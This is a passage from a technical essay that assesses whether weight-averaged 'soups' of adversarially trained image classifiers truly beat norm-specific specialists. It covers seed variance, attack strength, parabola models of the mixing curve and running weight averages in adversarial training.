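Two runs of the same training recipe give different networks, because the random seed affects things like the order of the training images. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a ResNet-18 against several norms at once, using five seeds for each of several methods. When they started from their $l_\infty$ model, the standard deviation of robust accuracy between seeds was between 0.2 and 0.8 points. They also trained a WideResNet-28-10, the architecture of the CIFAR-10 soups, from scratch with a different recipe. Its standard deviation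 was 0.7 points under $l_\infty$ attacks, where the average robust accuracy was 52.0%, 0.4 points under $l_2$ attacks and 0.3 points under $l_1$ attacks.

A spread of 0.7 points is large compared with these gains. If it reflects real differences between networks, someone who trained two $l_\infty$ specialists and kept the better one would gain about 0.4 points on average. The second specialist would take another 200 epochs to train, compared with only 10 for the soup's second member, but a half-point win over one particular specialist is still weak evidence about specialists in general.

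The spread matters less when a soup is compared only with its own base model. A soup with $w = 0.9$ is mostly $\theta_\infty$, so chance variation from the 200 epochs of base training affects both models and largely cancels out. The remaining variation comes from fine-tuning, and the soup takes only a tenth of that. In the networks of Kiss and colleagues, for example, clean accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, but the gain from mixing had one of only 0.14.

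Random variation between training runs doesn't cancel out of the comparison when the soup and the specialist have different ancestors, as when a soup built from $\theta_\infty$ is compared with $\theta_2$ under $l_2$ attacks. It cancels only partly when the specialist is a fine-tuned network such as $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$, because the ten epochs of fine-tuning may have gone badly by chance, and a soup that contains only part of the resulting change in weights would be less affected.

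Croce and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars for these comparisons. Their results come from particular networks, so we can't tell from them how often the recipe would produce a gain.

### An attack that works less well on the soup

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The comparison is still fair if the bound is too high by the same amount for both networks. But if it is two points too high for the specialist and two and a half points too high for the soup, the soup appears to win by half a point even when the two are equally robust.

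The 2023 experiments use AutoPGD, an attack from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Ordinary projected gradient descent uses a fixed step size, which the user has to guess. AutoPGD starts with steps twice as long as the radius of the threat model, to explore the whole allowed set, and checks its progress at intervals. In a 40-step run, the first check comes after nine steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, AutoPGD halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

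Step size isn't the only thing that can go wrong. The usual loss, cross-entropy, becomes almost flat when a network is very confident, and the computer may then round its gradient to zero. The attack has no direction to follow and fails, even if a damaging perturbation exists. Multiplying all the scores that a network gives to the classes by ten makes it more confident without changing a single label, so it can make a network look robust for no good reason. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

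$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, $y$ is the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If a picture of a horse gets 5 for horse, 3 for deer and 1 for dog, the DLR is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. With scores of 50, 30 and 10 it is still $-0.5$. The label changes once the attack pushes the value above zero.

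This matters for soups because averaging parameters can change the scale of the scores. Kiss and colleagues found that their mixtures' scores were approximately a constant multiple of the nearer network's scores. Croce and colleagues used the DLR loss for $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ attacks, so a change of scale can't explain those wins. They used cross-entropy for $l_1$ attacks, where a change of scale might have had some effect.

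Their default attack was still not the strongest available, because it didn't target particular wrong labels. Croce and Hein found that an attack targeting several wrong labels in turn was stronger on nearly all the CIFAR-10 networks they tested. On typical adversarially trained networks, targeting nine labels lowered $l_\infty$ robust accuracy by about one to three points. This drop varied between networks by more than the soup's likely gain. A soup with $w = 0.9$ is so close to its specialist that the drop is probably similar for both, but nobody has published the measurement.

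AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of AutoPGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the targeted DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten points. For typical adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, however, targeted AutoPGD alone gave a robust accuracy within about a quarter of a point of the full set's.

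Croce and colleagues tested the three-model CIFAR-10 soups with a stronger attack, targeted AutoPGD, so that $l_2$ win is unlikely to be due to a weak attack. They did not report the same test for the other wins, or AutoAttack results for any soup.

Gradients can mislead an attack in other ways too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Its new attacks broke six completely and one partially. It concluded that adversarial training itself doesn't cause the problem. A soup, though, was never itself attacked during training, so its gradients might be less informative than those of its members. This becomes less likely the closer the soup is to a trained network.

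Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of unreliable gradients that anyone could check for in a soup. Gradients are suspect if one large step fools the model on more images than many small steps, if attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them, or if random sampling finds damaging perturbations that the gradient attack missed. The attack's success rate should also rise with the perturbation radius and reach 100% when the radius is unlimited.

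### Smooth curves and repeated wins

The pattern of the 2023 wins is the strongest argument that they are not due to chance. Robustness varies smoothly with the mixing weight, and soups beat specialists for two pairs of norms, on two datasets and with more than one architecture.

Smoothness suggests that the attack didn't give erratic results, since those would make the scores of neighbouring soups erratic too. Kiss and colleagues also argue that when accuracy changes smoothly, the best score on the test pictures is a fair guide to what mixing can achieve, because there are few really different candidates to choose from. But smoothness doesn't rule out luck in the test pictures, because a set that happens to favour $w = 0.9$ will also favour 0.85 and 0.95, producing a smooth hump.

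Repeated wins are better evidence than a single win, though these are not independent, because the CIFAR-10 soups share test images and base models. For the $l_\infty$ specialist, the best soup lay on opposite sides of $w = 1$ on the two datasets, and searching both sides makes a chance win more likely. Still, chance alone would have to produce wins in many comparisons at once, so at least some of the gains are probably real, particularly those over briefly fine-tuned specialists, whose training had left more room for improvement. The half-point gain over the fully trained specialist on ImageNet is much less certain.

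### A protocol for establishing a gain

A convincing test would use standard methods, and most of the extra cost would be in repeating the training.

1. Name the pair of norms, the attack and the specialist before looking at any results, and give the specialist the same extra training as the soup's other member.
2. Train at least five base models with different seeds and fine-tune each one. If the gain varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, five runs would fix its average to within about 0.4 points either way, which is just enough to tell a half-point gain from zero.
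3. Choose one mixing weight for all five soups, using pictures that played no part in training and will play none in the final score. The cheaper AutoPGD is good enough for this step.
4. Run AutoAttack afresh on each chosen soup and its specialist. Then try the perturbations found for each network on the other, and count a picture as correct only if the network withstands everything. Check the soup for the warning signs of misleading gradients. For the RobustBench leaderboard, Croce and colleagues also invite attacks designed for the particular network, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate.
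5. Publish $b$ and $c$ for every run, along with the gain, its paired standard error and the spread between runs.

The size of the test set limits what even this protocol can detect. With 4% disagreement, a single soup must win by about 0.4 points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to be two standard errors ahead. Detecting a gain of 0.2 points by the same standard would require 40,000 images.

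## How can a model trained for one attack be beaten on it at all?

In principle, a soup cannot beat an ideal specialist. Let $E(\theta)$ be the robust error of a network with parameters $\theta$, which is 100% minus its robust accuracy, taken over all pictures of the relevant kind and not only a test set. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim of adversarial training as minimising $E(\theta)$ over all parameter settings. Suppose a specialist $\theta^*$ reached this minimum. A soup $\theta^w$ with mixing weights $w$ has the same architecture, so its parameters are among those settings and $E(\theta^*) \le E(\theta^w)$. The soup can therefore at best tie with the specialist, whatever the mixing weights, whatever the other members trained against, and whether it interpolates or extrapolates.

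The argument doesn't cover output ensembles, because a single network of the same design usually can't reproduce the average of several networks' predictions. An ensemble could therefore beat even a perfect specialist.

If a soup really does win, the specialist must have missed the minimum by at least the size of the gain. That is easy to believe, because training solves a different problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta,\, x_i + \hat\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

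This problem uses $N$ training pictures in place of all possible pictures, the loss $L$ in place of the error, and $\hat\delta_i$, the perturbation found by a short attack, in place of the worst one. Training solves even this problem only approximately.

### Where training misses the minimum

Training follows one path through the space of parameters and stops somewhere along it. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) compared learning-rate schedules for $l_\infty$ training on CIFAR-10. Every schedule that lowered the rate smoothly had a worse best checkpoint than the one with sudden drops, so the smooth runs cannot have reached the lowest possible error. The stopping point matters too. In one run, robust overfitting raised robust error from 43.2% soon after the first drop in learning rate to 51.4% at the end. Choosing the checkpoint on held-out images,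 as Croce and colleagues did, avoids the worst of this overfitting but only finds the best point on one path, while a soup can reach points off that path.

In ordinary training, points between trained networks in weight space often have lower error than the networks themselves. Wortsman and colleagues measured error across the plane through a pre-trained CLIP network and two fine-tuned copies of it. The error formed a basin, and none of the three networks was at the bottom. They also fine-tuned networks with a range of values for a single training setting, such as the learning rate. In most cases, averaging the weights of the networks from the two ends of the range produced a better network than any in the range.

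The finite training set is another reason to expect that a specialist's weights won't be the best ones for its own attack. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs withstood attacks on 84% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures but only 43% of the test pictures. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy is less than ten points. *Asymmetric Valleys* (2019) suggests picturing the test loss as a shifted copy of the training loss. The weights that minimize the training loss then lie on a slope of the test loss, so a small move in one direction lowers the test loss and a move in the opposite direction raises it. Finding the direction that lowers it takes pictures from outside the training set, which can be used to score soups.

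Stopping training early narrows the gap between training and test robustness, but leaves the training loss further from its minimum. The same ResNet-18, stopped at around epoch 100, withstood attacks on only about 60% of the training images. The CIFAR-10 specialists came from selected checkpoints, so incomplete training may be as much of a problem for them as overfitting.

The loss also tracks the error rate only loosely. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Raising that probability from 1% to 10% lowers the loss by 2.3, but the network will usually still predict the wrong label. An increase from 49% to 51% guarantees a correct prediction, though it lowers the loss by only 0.04. The parameters with the lowest average loss therefore don't necessarily make the fewest errors.

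Robey and colleagues argue that the mismatch does more harm when the attack uses the loss as well. To adapt their example to ten classes, suppose one perturbation leaves the network giving 11% to the correct label, 9% to one wrong label and 10% to each of the other eight. The prediction is still correct, but the loss is 2.21. A second perturbation leaves 49% on the correct label and 51% on a wrong one, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first, harmless perturbation, and the network then trains on it.

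Robey and colleagues conclude that this kind of training isn't guaranteed to improve robustness. The mismatch may matter little in practice. They designed a method that instead trains on the perturbation that pushes a wrong label's score furthest above the correct label's, and it made networks about as robust as standard adversarial training does. Still, the gains reported for soups are so small that even a minor mismatch could account for them.

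Finally, the specialists' training used a weaker attack than the test did. The test attack took 40 steps, but Croce and colleagues trained with 10 steps on CIFAR-10 and, for $l_\infty$ and $l_2$, only two on ImageNet. A network can learn to resist the perturbations that a two-step search finds and still be vulnerable to others. The ImageNet training also blended pictures together, softened their labels, skipped layers at random and penalised large weights. These measures usually help on new pictures, but they are further reasons not to expect the specialist to reach exactly the lowest possible $l_\infty$ error.

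Anyone who has the networks could find out which of these shortfalls matters without training anything new. They would first measure the training loss of soups along the line between the specialist and the other model, using the training pictures and the training attack. If any soup has a lower loss than the specialist, the optimisation was incomplete. They could then switch to the 40-step attack, to error instead of loss, and to test pictures, one at a time, and see which switch changes which point on the line is best. The 2023 paper reports only robust accuracy on test pictures.

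### The straight line between two models

A simple model shows how a worse network can improve a better one. It is an illustration and has not been fitted to any measurements. Let $t$ be the share of the other model in the soup, so that $t = 0$ is the specialist, $t = 1$ is the other model, and the specialist's mixing weight is $w = 1 - t$. Suppose that robust error on the test pictures, in percent, follows a parabola:

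$$E(t) = E_0 - bt + at^2, \qquad a > 0.$$

$E_0$ is the specialist's error, $b$ is the rate at which error falls as the soup starts to move away from the specialist, and $a$ sets how sharply the curve bends upwards. At the lowest point the slope $-b + 2at$ is zero, which gives

$$t^* = \frac{b}{2a}, \qquad E_0 - E(t^*) = bt^* - at^{*2} = at^{*2}.$$

The second expression is the gain of the best soup. As Wortsman and colleagues point out, an upward-bending curve doesn't by itself guarantee that a soup wins, because its lowest point may be at one of the ends. For a soup between the two models to win, $b$ must be positive.

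The gain can also be written in terms of how much worse the other model is on this attack. Call that difference $D$. Then

$$D = E(1) - E(0) = a - b = a(1 - 2t^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{D\,t^{*2}}{1 - 2t^*}.$$

This holds for $t^*$ below one half. At one half the two models tie, and above it the supposed specialist is worse.

For example, if $E(t) = 50 - 2t + 10t^2$, the specialist has an error of 50% and the other model 58%, so $D = 8$. The best soup is at $t^* = 2/20 = 0.1$, or $w = 0.9$, where the error is $50 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 49.9\%$. The gain is 0.1 points, and the formula with $D$ gives the same value: $8 \times 0.01 / 0.8 = 0.1$. Soups beat the specialist when $t$ is below 0.2 and do worse when it is above 0.2. An equal mixture has an error of 51.5%.

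The soup beats the specialist because the benefit of mixing in the other model grows in proportion to $t$, that model's share of the average, while the harm grows in proportion to $t^2$. At $t = 0.1$, the benefit is 0.2 points and the harm is 0.1. At $t = 1$, which is the other model alone, the benefit is 2 points and the harm is 10.

Adding one more parameter shows what the soup misses. Imagine networks with just two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and robust error

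$$E(x, y) = 49.5 + 10\big[(x - 0.1)^2 + (y - 0.2)^2\big].$$

Suppose the specialist is at $(0, 0)$ and the other model is at $(1, 0)$. Their errors are again 50% and 58%, and the error along the line between them is the same parabola as before. But the bottom of the bowl is now off the line, at $(0.1, 0.2)$, with an error of 49.5%. The best soup therefore recovers only a fifth of the half-point gap between the specialist and the bottom. A better training run could recover all of it, so beating one specialist (level 2) doesn't imply beating the best obtainable one (level 3).

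The same geometry holds with millions of parameters. Zhang, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *Lookahead Optimizer*, derived the best point on a line for any loss shaped like a bowl:

$$t^* = \frac{d^{\top} A\,(\theta_{\min} - \theta_{\text{specialist}})}{d^{\top} A\, d}, \qquad d = \theta_{\text{other}} - \theta_{\text{specialist}}.$$

Here $\theta_{\min}$ is the bottom of the bowl and the matrix $A$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. They needed the formula for a training method that repeatedly moves part of the way from old parameters to newer ones, but it also applies to a soup. The best point lies between the two models when the change made by fine-tuning points partly towards the bottom, with sharply curving directions counting for more. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any useful one, which may be why Kiss and colleagues gained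 almost nothing by mixing a network with random points.

### When the best point lies beyond the specialist

Reversing the sign of $b$ gives $E(t) = 50 + 2t + 10t^2$. Any step towards the other model now raises the error, which reaches 62% at $t = 1$. The lowest point is at $t^* = -0.1$, or $w = 1.1$, so the other model helps only by showing which direction to move away from. The error there is $50 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 49.9\%$, which is again a gain of 0.1 points. With $D = 12$, the formula gives the same gain, $12 \times 0.01 / 1.2 = 0.1$. In the two-parameter picture, the bottom of the bowl has moved to $(-0.1, 0.2)$, on the far side of the specialist.

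Unless $b$ is exactly zero, a parabola has a better point on one side of the specialist, so we should expect the best weight to differ from 1 for almost any imperfect specialist. The side on which the best weight falls and the size of the gain are more informative. For $l_\infty$ attacks on soups of $\theta_\infty$ and $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$, the best weight was 0.9 on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a positive $b$, and above 1 on ImageNet, which corresponds to a negative $b$.

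The CIFAR-10 specialist may have specialised too far, while the ImageNet specialist, which was trained against a two-step attack, may not have specialised far enough. The sign of $b$ can't confirm this, because fine-tuning changes more than the kind of attack a network resists.

Extrapolation usually has a different effect. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) found that moving a pre-trained model away from its fine-tuned version makes it worse at the fine-tuning task but barely changes its performance on other tasks. If robustness behaves the same way, the ImageNet soups with $w$ above 1 lost $l_2$ robustness while their $l_\infty$ robustness barely changed. The small $l_\infty$ gain is consistent with this, but Croce and colleagues plotted only the $l_\infty$ scores of these soups.

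### How large a gain the parabola allows

Croce and Hein measured $D$ for several networks. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a large $l_\infty$ network under $l_\infty$ attacks fell from 65.6% to 47.4% after three epochs of fine-tuning against $l_2$, a loss of about 18 points. On ImageNet, one epoch lowered the accuracy of two vision transformers by 4.4 and 5.8 points, though with an $l_2$ radius of 2 instead of 4. The scores that Croce and colleagues plotted for their ImageNet transformer suggest a loss of about 4 points at most. The table shows the gain the parabola implies for losses of 18 and 5 points.

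| Best mixing weight of the specialist | Gain if $D = 18$ | Gain if $D = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.20 points | 0.33 points |
| 0.9 | 0.23 points | 0.06 points |
| 1.1 | 0.15 points | 0.04 points |
| 1.2 | 0.51 points | 0.14 points |
| 1.3 | 1.01 points | 0.28 points |

On CIFAR-10, a best weight of 0.9 implies a gain of about a quarter of a point, or about 23 of the 10,000 test pictures. A gain of a full point at that weight would require $D = 80$, which is impossible for a specialist that withstands attacks on only 50–55% of pictures. On ImageNet, the plotted weights stop at about 1.3, so the gain should be no more than about 0.3 points, or 14 of the 5,000 pictures. If the parabola is roughly right, both gains over the fully trained $l_\infty$ specialist are close to the limit of what these test sets can detect. Much larger gains, if carefully measured, would show that the parabola is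 wrong.

The gain is $b^2/4a$, so for a given initial slope $b$, a partner that loses more robustness makes the curve bend more sharply and reduces the gain. The table therefore doesn't show that a worse partner makes a better soup, because a larger $D$ implies a larger gain only when the position of the best soup is fixed.

### What the parabola leaves out

The formula with $D$ uses the other model's error, at the far end of the line, to calculate how sharply the curve bends near the specialist. Real curves may be less regular than this assumes. *Asymmetric Valleys* reports that the loss around a trained network often rises more steeply on one side than on the other. If $l_\infty$ error climbs quickly at first and then levels off, the curve bends more sharply near the specialist than $D$ suggests, and the gain for a given best weight is larger than in the table.

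A parabola that bends upwards also can't represent a loss barrier. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks from the same starting values on differently ordered data. They found almost no barrier for logistic regression, whose loss is bowl-shaped. For eight-layer networks trained with the Adam optimiser, the error at the midpoint between the two networks was about 70 points above their average error, even though the layers were linear. Soup members share far more of their training than those pairs did, so a barrier that large is unlikely, but a smaller one would be enough to spoil the estimates in the table.

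The argument that one side must be better also depends on a smooth loss curve, and the curve can have a corner because the attacker chooses a new perturbation for every soup. Suppose one perturbation of a picture causes a loss of $1 + t$ and another a loss of $1 - t$. The attacker picks whichever is larger, so the loss is $1 + |t|$. This has a sharp corner at the specialist, where $t = 0$, and rises on both sides, so neither interpolation nor extrapolation helps. Averaging over thousands of pictures smooths out most such corners.

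The parabola also doesn't explain the value of $b$. A positive $b$ could come from the averaging itself, the extra epochs of training, or something useful the network learned from $l_2$ attacks, and the curve would look the same in all three cases.

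## How much of the gain could come from weight averaging alone?

The $l_2$ training may have contributed nothing to the gain. Averaging the weights of compatible robust networks might help against whichever attacks those networks have learned to resist. If so, mixing $\theta_\infty$ with a second $l_\infty$ network would work at least as well as mixing it with $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$. This is plausible because averaging weights within a single $l_\infty$ training run has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 1.5 points, more than the quarter of a point or so that the parabola implies for the soup at $w = 0.9$.

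### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is a fall in robust accuracy on test pictures late in adversarial training, while robust accuracy on the training pictures is still rising. Clean accuracy keeps improving on both sets, so it can't be used to detect the problem. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) plots training runs of a WideResNet-28-10 in which the fall began shortly after the learning rate dropped. The fall disappeared when 500,000 pictures labelled by another classifier were added. This suggests that the network had been learning details of its 50,000 training pictures that did not carry over to new ones.

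Croce and colleagues kept only the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, which discarded the network's weights from every other point in training, including many that were almost as robust. A running weight average uses them too.

### Averaging one network over its own training

A running weight average is a second copy of the parameters that moves a little towards the network after each training step:

$$\bar\theta_t = \tau\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\tau)\,\theta_t.$$

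Training continues from $\theta_t$ without using the copy, which replaces the network at test time. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) lists this exponential average among the most common averaging techniques in machine learning.

The decay rate $\tau$ controls how quickly older parameters fade. Writing out the recursion gives

$$\bar\theta_t = (1-\tau)\big(\theta_t + \tau\,\theta_{t-1} + \tau^2\,\theta_{t-2} + \cdots\big),$$

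where the weights are positive and add to one. A running average is therefore a soup whose members are earlier states of one network. It draws mainly on the last $1/(1-\tau)$ steps. For $\tau = 0.9975$ that is 400 steps, or about one epoch on CIFAR-10 when each step uses 128 pictures.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) tried such averages in adversarial training in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, and knew of no earlier study that had. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks against $l_\infty$ attacks at the usual radius. For each decay rate, they trained two networks, kept the one more robust on held-out images, and tested it on the full test set with AutoPGD and a strong targeted attack. They repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra images.

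| Decay rate | Steps covered, roughly | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, extra pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| no averaging | 1 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 50.46% | 58.12% |
| 0.975 | 40 | 50.65% | 58.37% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51.37% | 58.69% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 52.31% | 58.19% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 52.21% | 57.16% |

Averaging over a few dozen steps had no effect, but averaging over several hundred added about 1.5 points when the network trained only on CIFAR-10. Little of this gain is due to luck. The unaveraged score is the mean of ten networks with a spread of 0.23 points, so keeping the better of two would add at most about 0.13 points, and the three longest averages all scored above 52%. With the extra images, the best gain was only 0.7 points, and the longest average lowered the score. Those runs had 19,500 steps instead of 78,000, so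 an average over 1,000 steps covered a larger share of training.

Averaging also made the result less sensitive to the choice of checkpoint. The averaged network stayed near its best robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, while the unaveraged one peaked only briefly.

The unaveraged network in this experiment has the same architecture, training length, number of attack steps and learning-rate schedule as the 2023 CIFAR-10 specialist, so a running average would probably have improved $\theta_\infty$ by more than the soup did. Other small changes to the recipe also helped. Gowal and colleagues reached 51.81% by training with perturbations a fifth larger than the test allowed, and 51.68% by using 512 images per step.

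### Members that are equally robust but make different mistakes

Rebuffi and colleagues proposed that weight averaging helps most when successive states of the network stay equally robust. They likened a running average of the weights to an ensemble whose members are the same network at different points in training. Ensembles work best when their members are all strong but make different mistakes. During robust overfitting, each new state is weaker than the last, so the average includes increasingly weak members.

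To test this, they varied data augmentation, the random alteration of training pictures. Standard practice on CIFAR-10 is to pad each picture and crop it at random. CutMix also replaces part of one picture with a patch from another. All the networks trained for 400 epochs with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on a picture and on its perturbed version. Without weight averaging, the networks overfitted when trained with padding and cropping but not when trained with CutMix.

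| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.5 points |
| padding and cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.8 points |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% | about 5 points |

The last two rows support the hypothesis. CutMix was slightly worse than the standard method until averaging put it three points ahead. MixUp, which blends two whole pictures and also prevents robust overfitting, went from behind to ahead too, but by only 0.9 points.

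The first row doesn't fit this explanation well. A network that sees the same unaltered images in every epoch should overfit the most, yet averaging improved it the most. One possible reason is that even its best checkpoint was poor, which left a lot of room for improvement. Equal robustness may therefore help averaging without being necessary for it.

The second half of the hypothesis, that the members should make different mistakes, has direct support. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three states from one CutMix run with nearly the same robust accuracy. On average, each state failed on 888 of the 10,000 test pictures that both of the others classified correctly under attack. Averaging predictions would obviously exploit such differences. Averaging weights does nearly the same if the members are close together, because the scores $f$ that a network gives to the classes then change almost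 linearly with its parameters:

$$f\Big(\sum_i w_i\theta^i\Big) \approx \sum_i w_i f(\theta^i).$$

Weight averaging approximates an output ensemble, which averages its members' predictions, and the error in this approximation grows with the square of the distance between members. In one comparison, weight averaging did better than the ensemble. An ensemble of two separately trained CutMix networks scored 56.35%, about one percentage point less than a single network with a running average of its weights.

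Running averages of the weights also overfit. With padding and cropping, the averaged network slowly lost robustness after the learning rate dropped, as overfitted weights replaced older ones in the average. Averaging over more steps didn't solve this. The best decay rate for this augmentation was 0.9925, and higher rates included too many degraded weights. With CutMix, averaging over more steps was always better.

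### The middle of the bowl, or a flatter bowl?

In the simplest account, training leaves a network scattered around the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, and averaging cancels some of the scatter. Suppose two networks lie in the same bowl, each displaced at random by the same typical amount, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their displacements. The expected excess loss of their soup, as a fraction of one network's, is

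$$w^2 + (1-w)^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho \;=\; 1 - 2w(1-w)(1-\rho).$$

If the networks' displacements are independent, an equal mixture removes half of the excess loss, and a soup with $w = 0.9$ removes 18%. Averaging removes none of it when the displacements are identical.

The bowl in this account curves equally sharply everywhere, so the loss is no flatter at the average than at its members. In the flat-minimum explanation, averages also end up where the loss rises slowly in most directions. This would help if the test loss were a shifted copy of the training loss, because a shift that raises the loss by 1 unit in a wide bowl raises it by 4 units in a bowl that curves four times as sharply.

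Gowal and colleagues and Rebuffi and colleagues both cite a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, which argued that weight averaging flattens the adversarial loss and narrows the gap between training and test robustness. Better evidence comes from adversarial weight perturbation, the 2020 method that trains for flatness directly. It adds a second attacker, who perturbs the parameters instead of the picture:

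$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\mu \in \Gamma} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta + \mu,\; x_i + \delta_i,\; y_i).$$

At each step, the method first finds perturbations $\delta_i$ that raise the loss on $m$ images. It then finds a small change $\mu$ to the parameters $\theta$, within a permitted set $\Gamma$, that raises the loss further, and updates $\theta$ to lower the loss with that change applied. Gowal and colleagues report that this flattened the loss and gave 56.17% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data. They suspected that weight averaging already does something similar. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) still describes the shape of the loss around a network's weights as strongly correlated with robustness on new images.

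A correlation doesn't establish the cause, and flatness is hard to define. In a network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, multiplying all the weights entering a unit by ten and dividing the weights leaving it by ten doesn't change the network's predictions. But the loss then curves more sharply along some weights and less sharply along others. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) notes that curvature measures can be sensitive to such rescaling and usually hold the perturbed pictures fixed while the weights move. The paper used a rescaled plot of the loss instead, but its results left open whether flatter networks are always more robust.

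*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) raises a stronger objection. It studies training against a one-step attack, which takes little compute but can fail suddenly. Within 100 training steps, a ResNet-18's accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while the accuracy of a running average of its weights stayed between 44% and 46%. Among soups on the line from the average to the failed network, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77% of its starting value. A flat training loss therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, at least when the training attack is weak. This failure differs from robust overfitting, so it doesn't refute the flat-minimum explanation for ordinary adversarial training, but it does mean that flatness has to be measured with a strong attack.

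### Averaging in work from 2025 and 2026

Many adversarial training recipes now routinely include weight averaging. In Pan's benchmark results for ordinary multi-step $l_\infty$ training, averaging raised robust accuracy from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10, from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 17.0% to 19.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

The six-point gain on CIFAR-10 is four times the 2020 gain, but the starting point was weak. Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 scored 48.1% under $l_\infty$ attacks, though with a different recipe and test. Averaging seems to repair defects in a training run, so its benefit depends on how many defects there are. These figures are therefore not enough to work out exactly how much a running average would have added to $\theta_\infty$.

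Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, combine a running average with mixing across norms. In one version of their method, a network $\theta_1$ trains against $l_\infty$ attacks and a network $\theta_2$ against $l_2$ attacks, and a third, "global" set of parameters follows their mixture:

$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\theta_1 + (1-\gamma)\theta_2\big).$$

Later in training, both networks restart from $\theta_g$ at regular intervals, which keeps their weights close enough to average. Wang, Mo and colleagues report a better balance between the two kinds of robustness than earlier methods. However, $\theta_g$ averages over both time and norms, so we can't tell from its success which kind of averaging matters. Training both networks against $l_\infty$ attacks, with everything else unchanged, would be an informative comparison.

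### Training the mixing weights

Huang's 2023 thesis on learned soups comes closer to testing averaging alone, because the models it averages differ in their fine-tuning but not in the attack norm they are robust to. Averaging the fine-tuned checkpoints improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy, and training the mixing weights under attack sometimes produced a more robust soup than choosing them by grid search.

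In its simplest form, training the mixing weights means solving

$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{i} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta_p(x_i)} L\Big(\sum_j w_j\theta^j,\; x_i + \delta,\; y_i\Big).$$

The checkpoints $\theta^j$ stay fixed and only the mixing weights $w_j$ change. Each step computes new perturbations against the current soup, so the mixing weights have to suit perturbations that no member was trained on.

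These results suggest that robust checkpoints can be worth averaging even when they were all trained against the same norm. They don't show whether such a soup beats the most robust network obtainable with the same training, since Huang's aim was a better balance between robustness and clean accuracy. If the weight given to each checkpoint is learned on the pictures used to train them, the procedure could favour overfitted checkpoints, because they have a low loss on those pictures.

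### Does this explain the 2023 soups?

Croce and colleagues knew about running averages, since Rebuffi and Gowal were on the team and the paper cites both of their earlier studies. But the paper describes a running average only for the ImageNet transformer. With a decay rate of 0.9999, that average covers about 10,000 steps, or roughly 32 of the 300 epochs.

If interpolation helps by averaging out random variation in the weights, it should help a specialist that is a single checkpoint and do little for one that is already an average. The results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, where the specialist was apparently a single checkpoint, mixing in some of the other network helped. On ImageNet, where the specialist was already an average, the best soup lay beyond the specialist, away from the other network.

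Averaging could produce a best weight of 0.9 on CIFAR-10 even if the $l_2$ training did nothing but harm. Suppose that scatter adds 1.5 points to the $l_\infty$ error of each network, independently, and that $l_2$ fine-tuning costs the second network another 12 points. If $t = 1 - w$ is the second network's share, the soup's excess error is

$$1.5\,\big[t^2 + (1-t)^2\big] + 12t^2 \;=\; 1.5 - 3t + 15t^2.$$

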